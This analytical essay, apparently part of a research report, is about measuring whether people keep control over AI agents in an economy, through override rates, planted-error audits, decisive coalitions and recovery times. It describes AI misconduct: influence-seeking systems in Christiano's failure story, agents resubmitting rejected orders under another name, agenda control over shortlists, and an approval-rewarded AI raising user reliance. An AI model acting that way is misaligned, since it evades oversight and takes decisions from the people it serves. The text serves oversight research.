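Such records would be more objective than a manager's answer to a questionnaire, but how long an agent works is a poor guide to how important its work is. An agent might spend six hours compiling a stock report that nobody reads, or ten seconds committing 20,000 euros. The average time could rise because users trust the agents more or set them longer tasks, or because a new model works more slowly. An analyst would also need to know what each agent was allowed to do.

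A provider also sees only what happens in its own product. If the wholesaler's buyer checks the agent's orders in a separate stock program and cancels two of them, the provider's records may show an agent that worked all day without interruption. The records may also show hundreds of approvals without revealing that the buyer never read the orders.

### Adoption is not disempowerment

The main objection to all of these measures, including those not yet built, is that they do not distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a blog post, makes this objection to many proposed measures. Programmers who let AI write all of their code have not necessarily lost anything important, and many would be glad of the help. The government in the earlier example, whose agents send lorries to a flooded region in an hour,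 relies more on AI and gets more of what it wants.

One open research question that Kulveit and colleagues list is how to distinguish AI that usefully extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

Combining several measures does not answer the objection either. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture an economy of AI agents, because investment, adoption, robots, electricity use and jobs appear in separate statistics, and it proposes reading them together. That would give a fuller picture of how much AI an economy contains, but every one of those indicators could rise while people remained in charge.

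Two economies can look the same on these measures even if people can still redirect the AI systems in only one of them. Suppose AI agents place 60 per cent of firms' orders in two imaginary countries, North and South, which also have the same workers' share of income, AI share of GDP, level of unsupervised spending and survey results. Owners in North can change their agents' goals within a day, but owners in South can't, because the agents have built up thousands of interlocking arrangements with each other and nobody knows which ones to change.

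Then scientists discover that a common cattle feed contaminates milk, and both parliaments ban the feed. Owners in North give their agents the new rule on Monday, and by Tuesday the dairies are buying other feed. Owners in South are just as willing to obey, but their agents keep buying the banned feed through intermediaries and under other names. A statistician comparing the two countries on the Sunday before the ban would have found no difference. South's economy might even have looked healthier if its agents had been slightly cheaper to run.

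North's advantage has limits. Its owners can redirect the agents, but households can do so only if the owners respond to them or the law compels the owners to. The owners also need to know what their instructions will do. The blog post says, roughly, that someone given a remote control for the universe gains little power without learning what the buttons do. If northern owners could change a goal in a day but never predict which goods would then disappear from the shops, they would be little better off than the southerners.

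The post suggests adding other evidence to adoption figures, such as interviews with users, their reports of whether they feel less in control, and tests of how well they can predict what a system will do. A researcher who asked a dozen dairy managers in the two countries to describe the last time they had changed an agent's goal would probably have found the difference in an afternoon. Self-reports could mislead, since a southern manager who had never tried to change a goal might sincerely say that he could.

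### What exposure can and cannot establish

The activity measures still help show how much people stand to lose. Let a be the share of an economy's production that AI systems direct, and let c be the fraction of that share that people cannot redirect. The share directly out of people's control is a × c.

| Country | a: share AI directs | c: fraction people can't redirect | a × c |
|---|---|---|---|
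| North | 60 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| South | 60 per cent | 1 | 60 per cent |
| West | 20 per cent | 1 | 20 per cent |

West has lost control of a fifth of its production and North of none, but a ranking by adoption alone would place North above West and level with South. Surveys, national accounts and usage records can help to estimate exposure (a), but none of them provides c.

Because c cannot be greater than 1, exposure is an upper limit on the share of production that AI systems can directly take out of human control. The American figures give a rough idea of that limit. Around the end of 2025, firms that reported using AI in any business function employed about a third of workers. AI systems could hardly have been directing production at the other firms unless managers were unaware of it. Many of the firms that did use AI must have resembled the bakery more than the distributor. The value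 of a was therefore probably far below a third, and has probably risen since, although nobody has measured it.

The limit applies only to direct effects. A company that processes card payments accounts for a tiny part of GDP, but if its AI agents stopped responding to anyone, shops across the country might be unable to sell food. Low exposure across the economy is therefore reassuring only if the exposed part includes nothing that everyone else depends on.

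Exposure could also serve as an early warning if c tends to rise with a, as it would if firms that relied on agents for years lost the staff who knew how to redirect them. This is plausible but needs testing. A researcher could ask distributors that adopted agents in different years to change one purchasing rule, then measure how long the change took to reach their orders. If the early adopters took no longer than the recent ones, rising adoption would be a much weaker reason for alarm.

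## Tests of whether people still decide

Approval records cannot show whether people still decide, because an approval may be nominal, meaning that the reviewer would have approved anything the system proposed. A firm where all approvals are nominal can still look well supervised, because every order has a person's name on it.

Reviewers can start deferring to automated recommendations without noticing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk AI systems to remain aware of this tendency. But an inspector can't observe awareness, so a useful test has to measure what reviewers do.

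In the interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation RAND, suggests watching three trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. He cares more about which way these measures are moving than about their current levels, because each decision to delegate may be sensible even if millions of them together leave nobody deciding anything.

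### Overrides, time and authority

The override rate is the share of an AI system's proposals that people reject or change. It doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones. If an agent proposes 1,000 orders, of which 20 are bad, and the manager rejects 20, the override rate is 2 per cent whether she found every bad order or rejected 20 at random to look diligent. If she chose at random, there is a two-in-three chance that she stopped none of the bad orders.

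A formula shows why the rate is so hard to interpret:

override rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f.

Here b is the share of proposals that are bad, d is the share of bad proposals the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of good proposals she rejects. In this example, perfect review (d = 1, f = 0) and random rejection (d = f = 0.02) both give an overall rejection rate of 0.02.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose 10 per cent of the agent's proposals are bad, and the manager rejects 90 per cent of the bad ones and none of the good ones. The override rate is then 9 per cent. It falls to 1.8 per cent if the agent improves until only 2 per cent of its proposals are bad. It also falls to 1.8 per cent if the agent stays the same but the manager misses four-fifths of the bad proposals she used to catch.

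A high rate of rejection does not prove that people are alert either. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used only 19.4 per cent of the replies that AI drafted for them. Usage rose from 12 to 20 per cent after refinements to the AI's prompts, which suggests that the drafts had become more useful rather than that the staff had become careless. Some drafts also went unused without being rejected, because the system drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which made up 80 per cent of the total.

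Time limits how much a reviewer can decide. A manager who approves three thousand orders in an eight-hour day has less than ten seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can check 240, or 8 per cent. That might be enough if the 240 include most of the bad orders, which depends largely on how the firm selects them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers and how competent the reviewers are.

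*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on how the amount of checking affects the share of errors a reviewer catches. The reviewer, an AI model, checked drafts containing planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines in company accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but they too must lose some accuracy if they have time for only one lookup.

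The same experiment shows why a reviewer might reasonably not check at all. Under its instructions, a lookup takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking a draft fully takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts (27/600) contain an error. On those figures, a manager whose agent gets 2 per cent of its orders wrong would save time by approving everything. So approval may become a formality because an agent has become reliable, even if nobody is lazy. The firm would then find out how much control it had lost only when the agent's error rate rose again.

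The range of decisions an agent may make is easier to observe. An agent might choose only order quantities in January, suppliers as well by June, and prices too by December. If the manager rejects 2 per cent of its orders throughout the year and spends the same time reviewing each one, neither the override rate nor the review time will show that the agent has taken over two more kinds of decision. An auditor could detect the change by listing, every few months, what the agent may decide and how much money it may commit.

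Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may keep ways to replace the system or revise the arrangement, so a longer list of delegated tasks does not by itself show that they have lost control.

### Planting known errors

An auditor can tell a careful reviewer from a random one by planting errors. Suppose the auditor adds 50 bad orders, about one in 600, to the 30,000 that each of two managers sees over ten working days. One manager catches 45 and the other catches 5.

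Those results are too far apart to be luck. With 50 errors, the first manager's true catch rate is probably between 79 and 96 per cent, and the second's between 4 and 21 per cent. Five errors would be too few, because someone who catches half of all bad orders would catch at least four of the five nearly a fifth of the time and could pass for a careful reviewer.

The catch rate also helps to estimate how many real errors get through. If a reviewer catches a share d of the planted errors and also rejects n orders that turn out to be genuinely bad, the number of bad orders she missed is roughly

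n × (1 − d)/d.

The first manager, with d = 0.9 and 18 genuine catches, has probably missed about 2 errors. The second, with d = 0.1 and 2 genuine catches, has probably missed about 18. These estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the managers will have missed more real errors than the auditor estimates.

An auditor must also count the good orders that a manager rejects, since a manager who rejected everything would catch all 50 bad ones. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes AI reviewers that checked the work of an AI agent using health records. When the reviewers saw only the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, yet they flagged 56 per cent of the cases in which the agent had done everything right. They became much better at telling good cases from bad when they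 could also see what the agent had done and what the records contained. A manager who sees only a total price may likewise miss bad orders and reject good ones, however carefully she reads it.

The auditor should also check whether each rejected order stays rejected. Suppose the manager catches 45 bad orders, but the agent resubmits 40 of them under another supplier's name and these go through. She noticed all 45 errors, but her decision held for only five. Planted orders therefore need a hidden label that blocks them just before they reach a supplier, so that the auditor can see which would have gone out.

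### How well people catch AI errors

Doctors caught only a minority of planted errors in an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors corrected these errors before sending the replies, which were not actually delivered.

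*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that doctors sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty AI-drafted messages unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not deal with the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. If asked, they would probably have said they were still in charge.

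The experiment was small, and the doctors could have been less careful than usual because there were no real patients. One error in every four or five drafts is also far more than most working systems produce. If people look harder when they keep finding mistakes, doctors might catch a smaller share of errors in a real clinic.

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, ran a much larger study with members of the public. Their paper, *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reports three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. The tasks were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The researchers used hidden prompts to randomly vary whether the AI was right. Participants accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to the account quoted in Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender'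 Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

In the third experiment, which tested a remedy, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others, PsyPost reports. So people can check more carefully if they have a reason to and soon find out when they are wrong. A purchasing manager usually has neither advantage, since the shortage caused by a bad order may appear weeks later in someone else's shop. But even the participants with the bonus and feedback missed more than half of the errors, and puzzles are a poor substitute for decisions that people make every day in their jobs.

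*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists further remedies, including asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. Asking for a reviewer's own judgement first can also help test whether she defers to the AI. Suppose a buyer writes down what she would order in 100 cases before seeing the agent's proposals, and her orders differ substantially from the agent's in 30 of them. If she then accepts the agent's version in all 30, she may be deferring to it, or she may have learned something from it. To help distinguish the two, the auditor should include some cases in which the agent is wrong.

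Firms could add AI reviewers, which sometimes catch more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not measure how often they flagged sound passages. A firm could use such systems to choose which orders a manager looks at, and she might then stop more bad orders in the same time. But if the AI reviewers also reject orders themselves, a high catch rate shows that the firm has good checks, not that a person decides anything.

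Planted errors also test only for mistakes that everyone agrees are mistakes. A manager who reliably notices an order for 900 cases of fish instead of 90 might not notice that the agent has gradually moved the firm's business from local farms to importers. No single order was wrong, but someone has to decide whether the firm wants the change. To test this, an auditor could ask the owners for their aims, then show the manager a series of orders that conflicts with one of those aims and see whether she objects.

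### Who can settle a decision

A single reviewer is the simplest case, but company boards, credit committees and parliaments decide as groups, and an AI system could join one or take over some of its work. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, study this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

Moon and Boudreaux's model uses decisive coalitions, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to settle the matter. They propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They argue that these measures can be compared across many kinds of decision.

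Take a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members can settle a matter, so the number of minimal coalitions is

5 × 4 × 3 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 10.

Each of the ten groups has three members, and each person belongs to six of the groups. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the people one at a time.

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI members only |
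|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, every winning coalition needs at least one person, and the three people can still decide alone if they agree. With three AI members, only the AI members can decide alone. The average number of people in a minimal winning coalition falls from 1.8 to 1.2 at that step, which is no larger than the fall at any other step, so an auditor who tracked only the average would not notice that the people could no longer outvote the AI members.

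The number of minimal coalitions stays at ten and their size stays at three, so the change shows only in their composition. Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power.

Another route is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If two of the five people leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. The group's composition still looks normal because every member is a person, but the size of a minimal coalition has fallen from three to two.

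The table assumes that the people decide for themselves how to vote. If one of the three people on a committee with two AI members approves whatever those two support, the AI members have three votes in practice, even though every winning coalition includes a person. An auditor therefore needs to count coalitions to find out whose agreement is required, and plant errors to find out whether those people check what they approve.

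AI members may also have influence out of proportion to their number if they share a model. Suppose each member of the committee is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Each then gets the result it voted for 11 times in 16. If the two AI members always vote together, they need only one of the three people to agree with them, so they get the result they voted for 14 times in 16. Each person's rate falls only from 11 to 10 times in 16, so the people would be unlikely to notice the change.

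With three AI members that share a model, the people's votes never matter. Nine of the ten minimal coalitions in the table would require the AI members to disagree with each other, which never happens, so the only one that forms in practice is the three AI members together.

This is a small example of the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They treat it as the point of irreversibility, so they also advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. But a single minimal coalition need not consist of AI systems. It could be a dictator, or a jury that must be unanimous, where only all twelve jurors together can reach a verdict and no juror has lost any say. The end state is therefore a sign of lost human control only when the coalition's size and membership also show that people have been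 left out.

Gafni (2025) gives a reason why such an end state might last. He studies groups that can vote to replace their own voting rule. In the version of his model where members' preferences are independent and unbiased and ties can go either way, dictatorship is the only rule that the group could never vote to replace. The dictator already gets his way, so he has no reason to vote for another rule, and nobody else's vote counts. The theorem suggests that people should not count on a vote to undo the end state, but it does not imply that other groups drift towards dictatorship. Gafni also examines different assumptions about what voters expect.

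### Who chooses the options

An AI system can have great influence over a committee without having a vote. Suppose the five people on a distributor's board must choose a new supplier. An AI system narrows ten candidates to two, and the board votes between them. There are still ten minimal coalitions, each of three people, as there were before the firm used AI.

But the AI system can now choose almost any winner. If it can predict how the board would vote on any pair, it only has to pair the supplier it favours with one that most members like less. This works for every supplier except one that would lose to all nine others, and at most one supplier can be in that position. So the AI system could pick the winner from at least nine of the ten suppliers, even though five people vote honestly and the majority always wins.

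Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and Boudreaux considers it the most subtle of the three routes, since people don't know about the options that an AI system has left out. Litvak's experiment provides some indirect support, because the seven planted errors that no AI reviewer found were all places where he had deleted information from the papers. People may do better at noticing omissions. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues caught them about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of the time. But those doctors had the patient's message in front of them, whereas a board that sees two suppliers may have no way to tell that eight others applied.

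An AI system could also draft the proposals itself. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), an AI mediator does this, and each member approves or rejects a proposal according to how far it is from their ideal. Suppose the five board members want to buy 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of their food abroad, and each approves any figure closer to their ideal than the present one. If the firm now buys 60 per cent abroad, a majority will approve any figure above 0 and below 60. If it now buys 32 per cent, a majority will approve only a figure between 28 and 32. The mediator therefore has the most freedom when people are most unhappy with how things are, which is also when they are most likely to ask for its help.

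An auditor can test for agenda control by showing people what the AI system left out. The board might rank all ten suppliers for each of a sample of 100 past decisions, and the auditor could then count how often the board's first choice was on the AI system's shortlist of two. A random shortlist would include it 20 per cent of the time. A figure of 95 per cent would suggest that the system was saving the board time and rarely leaving out the supplier it preferred. At 30 per cent, the board would usually be choosing from a shortlist that left out its first choice.

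The auditor should apply the same test to shortlists that people make. Secretaries and consultants have always influenced decisions by choosing what to put before a committee, so a score of 60 per cent for the AI system might be an improvement on theirs. The test works only if somebody other than the AI system can supply the full list of ten. If the system also found the suppliers, the auditor would need people to repeat the search for a few of the decisions.

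Other formal measures of human power can register this change where a count of voters does not. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures how many different goals a person could attain and how reliably. Someone who can be sure of getting any one of k outcomes has a power of log₂ k, so an owner who chooses freely among ten suppliers has about 3.3, and one who chooses between two has 1. The combined score for many people gives more weight to those with little power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) instead measures what a person can still guarantee whatever the AI advises. In its model, people follow advice more often the more they use it, and the habit fades with disuse. In one example, the best strategy for an AI rewarded for approval includes trying to increase people's reliance when sessions last sixteen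 rounds, but not when they last fifteen. A short test before a product goes on sale could therefore miss the problem. An auditor can count coalitions knowing only who can settle which decisions. Both of these measures cover more than that count, but they require a model of what people would do and what would follow from it, and nobody has one for an economy.

### From a committee to an economy

An economy has no membership list and rarely takes a vote, so an investigator could apply the idea of a decisive coalition to an actual decision, such as a distributor's change of supplier, and ask which people or AI systems could have settled it by agreeing. An AI agent that could sign the contract alone is a minimal coalition, but if the contract also needed the manager's signature, the two of them form one together. The investigator would then look at past disagreements to see whether the manager's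 refusals had stopped anything.

Nobody could examine every decision this way, and a simple random sample would consist almost entirely of small orders. An investigator would do better to choose the functions people depend on most, such as food, electricity, payments, credit and public spending, and sample routine orders, large contracts and rule changes separately within each. For example, if AI systems had settled 20 of 200 sampled contracts on their own, the share among all contracts would probably be between 7 and 15 per cent. Decisions such as a national budget are few enough to examine one by one.

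The investigator then has to choose how much weight to give each decision. Suppose that in a sample from food distributors, AI agents settled 90 orders alone and people settled 10 rule changes alone, such as new spending limits.

| How the investigator weights the sample | Share that people settled |
|---|---|
| Every decision counts equally | 10 per cent |
| A change of rules counts as much as nine orders | 50 per cent |
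| Only changes of rules count | 100 per cent |

All three figures describe the same firms. The last row is meaningful if the agents follow the rules people set, because those rules then determine the orders. If the agents ignore the new spending limits, people have decided very little. An investigator should therefore report routine decisions and rule changes separately, and check whether a rule change affects later orders.

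Weighting decisions by money could make a city's drinking water count for less than its advertising. Weighting them by the number of people who would suffer from a bad decision would correct this, but somebody would have to judge how much those people would suffer. Publishing separate results for water and advertising is better than hiding that judgement in a single figure for the economy.

Shared models matter more across an economy than in one committee. Suppose each of forty distributors has a purchasing committee of three people and two AI members, and all eighty AI members run on one model. Every committee passes the test that no coalition can decide without a person. But one update to the model could change eighty votes at once, and the AI members of each committee would need only one person's agreement to form a majority. An investigator who examined each committee separately would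 find nothing unusual.

It would make sense to treat AI members as one voter if they nearly always vote the same way. The investigator could give them the same 200 past cases and see how often they agree, especially on cases where people were divided or where the AI members turned out to be wrong. People can vote as a bloc too, for instance when one family owns several firms, and the investigator should also count that bloc as one voter.

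No government yet collects such data. Moon and Boudreaux note that existing evaluations of AI cover capabilities, safety and alignment but not the effect on who makes decisions, and they recommend tracking the make-up of decisive coalitions over time. They also propose a minimum level of human participation, which would depend on such records. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. But a model's effect will depend heavily on where firms use it. The same purchasing model could advise a buyer who checks its suggestions against her own list, or fill two seats on each of forty committees, so an audit of the model alone could not show whether people still decide what the shops sell.

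## Tests of whether people could take control back

Reversibility separates heavy delegation from loss of control. A distributor that gives AI members two of the five seats on its purchasing committee has delegated a great deal, but it keeps control if its buyers could do the whole job again next week. However, a country could have no workable way to take work back from its AI agents, because nobody else could do it, and still redirect what its economy produces if the agents followed every instruction. People there would still be in control for as long as the agents kept obeying.

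Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the capacity to prevent a failure from the capacity to recover from one, although the same institutions may provide both. A ministry that has checked only how well distributors supervise their agents knows little about recovery. They also point out that a society can recover without rebuilding its earlier institutions and technology. Likewise, a distributor could recover by switching to a simpler program, using another company's model, or having buyers use the telephone again.

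### A failure with no way back

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a society might lose the ability to recover before anything has gone badly wrong. Developers train AI systems and keep the ones that perform well. These may include systems that seek influence for its own sake, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Occasionally one fails openly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. People deal with each failure but keep handing over more work, until they could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well, because they stand to gain more from the aftermath of a disaster than from continuing to be useful.

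Christiano expects the disaster to come when a war, flood or cyberattack has already strained society. A few systems would fail in response and make the crisis worse. Others would then face conditions unlike those in their training and fail too, while frightened people made mistakes. People can rebuild after an ordinary accident, but here they would be left with capable systems they could not remove.

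Christiano's account is a story about how things might go, and he gives no measurements. He says any precise version of it is unlikely, and in the comments he says his median expectation is that people will align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. Being unable to recover from a failure also doesn't make the failure likely. For example, few cities could cope with a year without electricity, but outages that long are rare.

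But the story shows why a good safety record is weak evidence of recoverability. Society loses the ability to reverse course before the disaster, on a day when nothing unusual happens. Christiano adds that people who fix small failures promptly may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to the danger. Carl Shulman, replying to the post, argued that the middle ground is unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose almost everything. If he is right, whether people can still reverse course matters more than how much they have delegated.

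Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to assess directly whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. In their view, this ability requires maintaining people's expertise, the institution's knowledge of how it operates, and the arrangements through which people deliberate.

### The recovery-time condition

One way to turn this advice into a measurement is to compare times. People can take back a function they depend on only if

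time to notice + time to decide + time to replace the system < time they can do without it.

Planners who prepare individual companies for fires and power cuts have long made a similar comparison. Applying it to a country's food supply extends their method.

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, the AI purchasing agents at all forty of a country's food distributors stop placing usable orders. Managers take two days to realise this is more than a routine delay, and one more day to agree to do without the agents. Finding human buyers, calling suppliers and rebuilding the records takes another ten. Recovery therefore takes 13 days, but the shops and depots hold only five days' food, so the shelves are empty for eight days. The table shows how different preparations would change the outcome.

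| Preparation | Days to recover | Days the food lasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 1 + 10 = 13 | 5 | 8 days short |
| Stocks for 14 days | 2 + 1 + 10 = 13 | 14 | 1 day to spare |
| Trained buyers on call | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 | 5 | 1 day short |
| Trained buyers and stocks for 7 days | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 | 7 | 1 day to spare |
| Other suppliers deliver 85 per cent of normal from day 3 | 2 + 1 + 10 = 13 | About 16 | About 3 days to spare |

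In the last row, two days' stock remains when the other suppliers start. The shops then draw on it for only 15 per cent of each day's sales, so it lasts another 2/0.15 ≈ 13 days. For the stock to last until the distributors recover, the other suppliers have to provide at least 80 per cent of normal deliveries. If they provide only half, the stock runs out on day 7 and the shops have half their usual food for six days.

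A ministry would have to repeat the calculation for different goods, because a depot can hold a two-week supply of rice but not of fresh milk. It should also assume that another emergency is already under way. A country with trained buyers and seven days' stock passes with one day to spare, but it would fall a day short if a flood had already used up two days' food. This is why Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to begin during some other emergency.

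### When every firm needs the same replacement

A single distributor could recover from losing its AI agent far more easily than forty could if they all lost theirs at once, because unaffected distributors could cover for it. If the forty are equal in size, the other 39 can fill the gap by each delivering about 2.6 per cent more.

The firms would also compete for the same replacements. Suppose each distributor needs a team of specialists for ten days to restore purchasing by hand, and the country has four such teams. The first four distributors recover on day 13, as planned, but half of all the distributors have still not recovered on day 53, and the last four recover on day 103.

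If an auditor asked forty distributors separately whether they had a fallback, all forty could truthfully say yes while relying on the same wholesaler, which has room for only two new customers. The auditor would have to add up the claims on each fallback and compare the total with what it could supply. Switching to another company's AI model raises the same difficulty, since that company may not have the computing capacity for forty new customers at once. Its model may also share the fault that stopped the first one.

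The condition works less well for a gradual loss of control, because shops can stay full while the number of people who know the work falls. If a fifth of the remaining experienced buyers leave each year, and the distributors need a third of the original number to start again, they have about five years, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. A government that took four years to notice the problem and two more to pass a law would be too late.

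### Legal authority and technical access

Taking back control first requires somebody with the legal power to order it. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 is evidence that a state can block a popular AI service nationwide, though not completely. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that some software developers may have got round the ban with virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location.

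Banning an AI system would stop it but wouldn't restore the food supply. For that, a ministry might also need to make suppliers accept telephone orders, let rival distributors share depots, and decide whose deliveries come first. It could find out in advance whether it has the legal power to do this by asking its lawyers to draft the emergency order and mark every part that would need a new law. If parliament takes three weeks to pass one, those weeks count as part of the time to decide.

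The people in charge also need technical access, which means the passwords, the supplier contracts, records they can read without the agent, and a way to cancel orders the agent has already placed. Developers of advanced AI still have this kind of access to at least some of their own systems. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training and deployment after their agents acted outside their limits. The two companies compete closely, so the pauses are also evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a firm from stopping first.

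Cases in which a developer halted a training run or held back a release are much weaker evidence about control of an economy than about control of a single model. A developer that halts a training run controls the computers, employs the engineers who built the system and needs no other firm's consent. A model in training has no customers yet, and holding back a new release takes nothing away from people who rely on the old one. Nobody was waiting for a replacement, so the recovery-time condition set no deadline. A country that wanted to take back its food purchasing from AI agents would have to stop agents run by many separate firms, and get their work done some other way while keeping people fed.

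### Do people keep the skills?

People seem to do worse on their own soon after an AI system has been helping them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that would give them the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

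Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded weak participants, because people who couldn't do fractions could pass the check by using the chatbot. Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment, and the gap shrank. People who had used the chatbot solved 71 per cent of the problems, compared with 77 per cent for people who had worked alone, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Participants who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these two groups may have differed in other ways, though they had scored similarly beforehand.

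Each session lasted about 15 minutes, so the experiments measure only short-term losses of practice and effort. They can't show whether a buyer with twenty years' experience would forget how to buy.

A 2025 study of Polish doctors by Budzyń and colleagues comes closer to that question. Zhou (2025) describes its design and weaknesses in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, and afterwards used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

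The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so that difference doesn't explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

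A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent afterwards, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

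The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a true fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The Norwegian trial, which is not among the review's nine main studies, further weakens the case for rapid loss of skill.

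In both countries, however, the doctors kept handling the instrument and watching the screen while they had AI. A buyer whose agent does all the ordering gets no practice. Evidence from people who work alongside AI for a few months may therefore understate how much skill people lose when they hand over the whole job for years.

Skills could also disappear across an entire economy. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents an economic model in which personalized AI advice reduces the effort people put into learning, which society's stock of general knowledge depends on. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though each person still gets good advice. This result is theoretical, but it identifies a problem that studies of individual workers would miss. A distributor whose buyers have forgotten how to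 do their job can hire replacements only if other people still know how to do it.

### What happened when people lost the service

Interruptions to AI services can show whether workers have enough spare capacity to cope. The same Italian ban is the best-known case. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the work of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before and after they lost access to ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the study found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their code, and that less experienced programmers did more and better work without ChatGPT.

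This suggests that programmers could easily do without ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, less than half a year after its launch. They had hardly had time to forget their old methods, and no firm had yet rebuilt its purchasing around AI agents. Some of the programmers may never have used ChatGPT, and others may have kept using it through private networks, so the measured effect could be smaller than the true effect.

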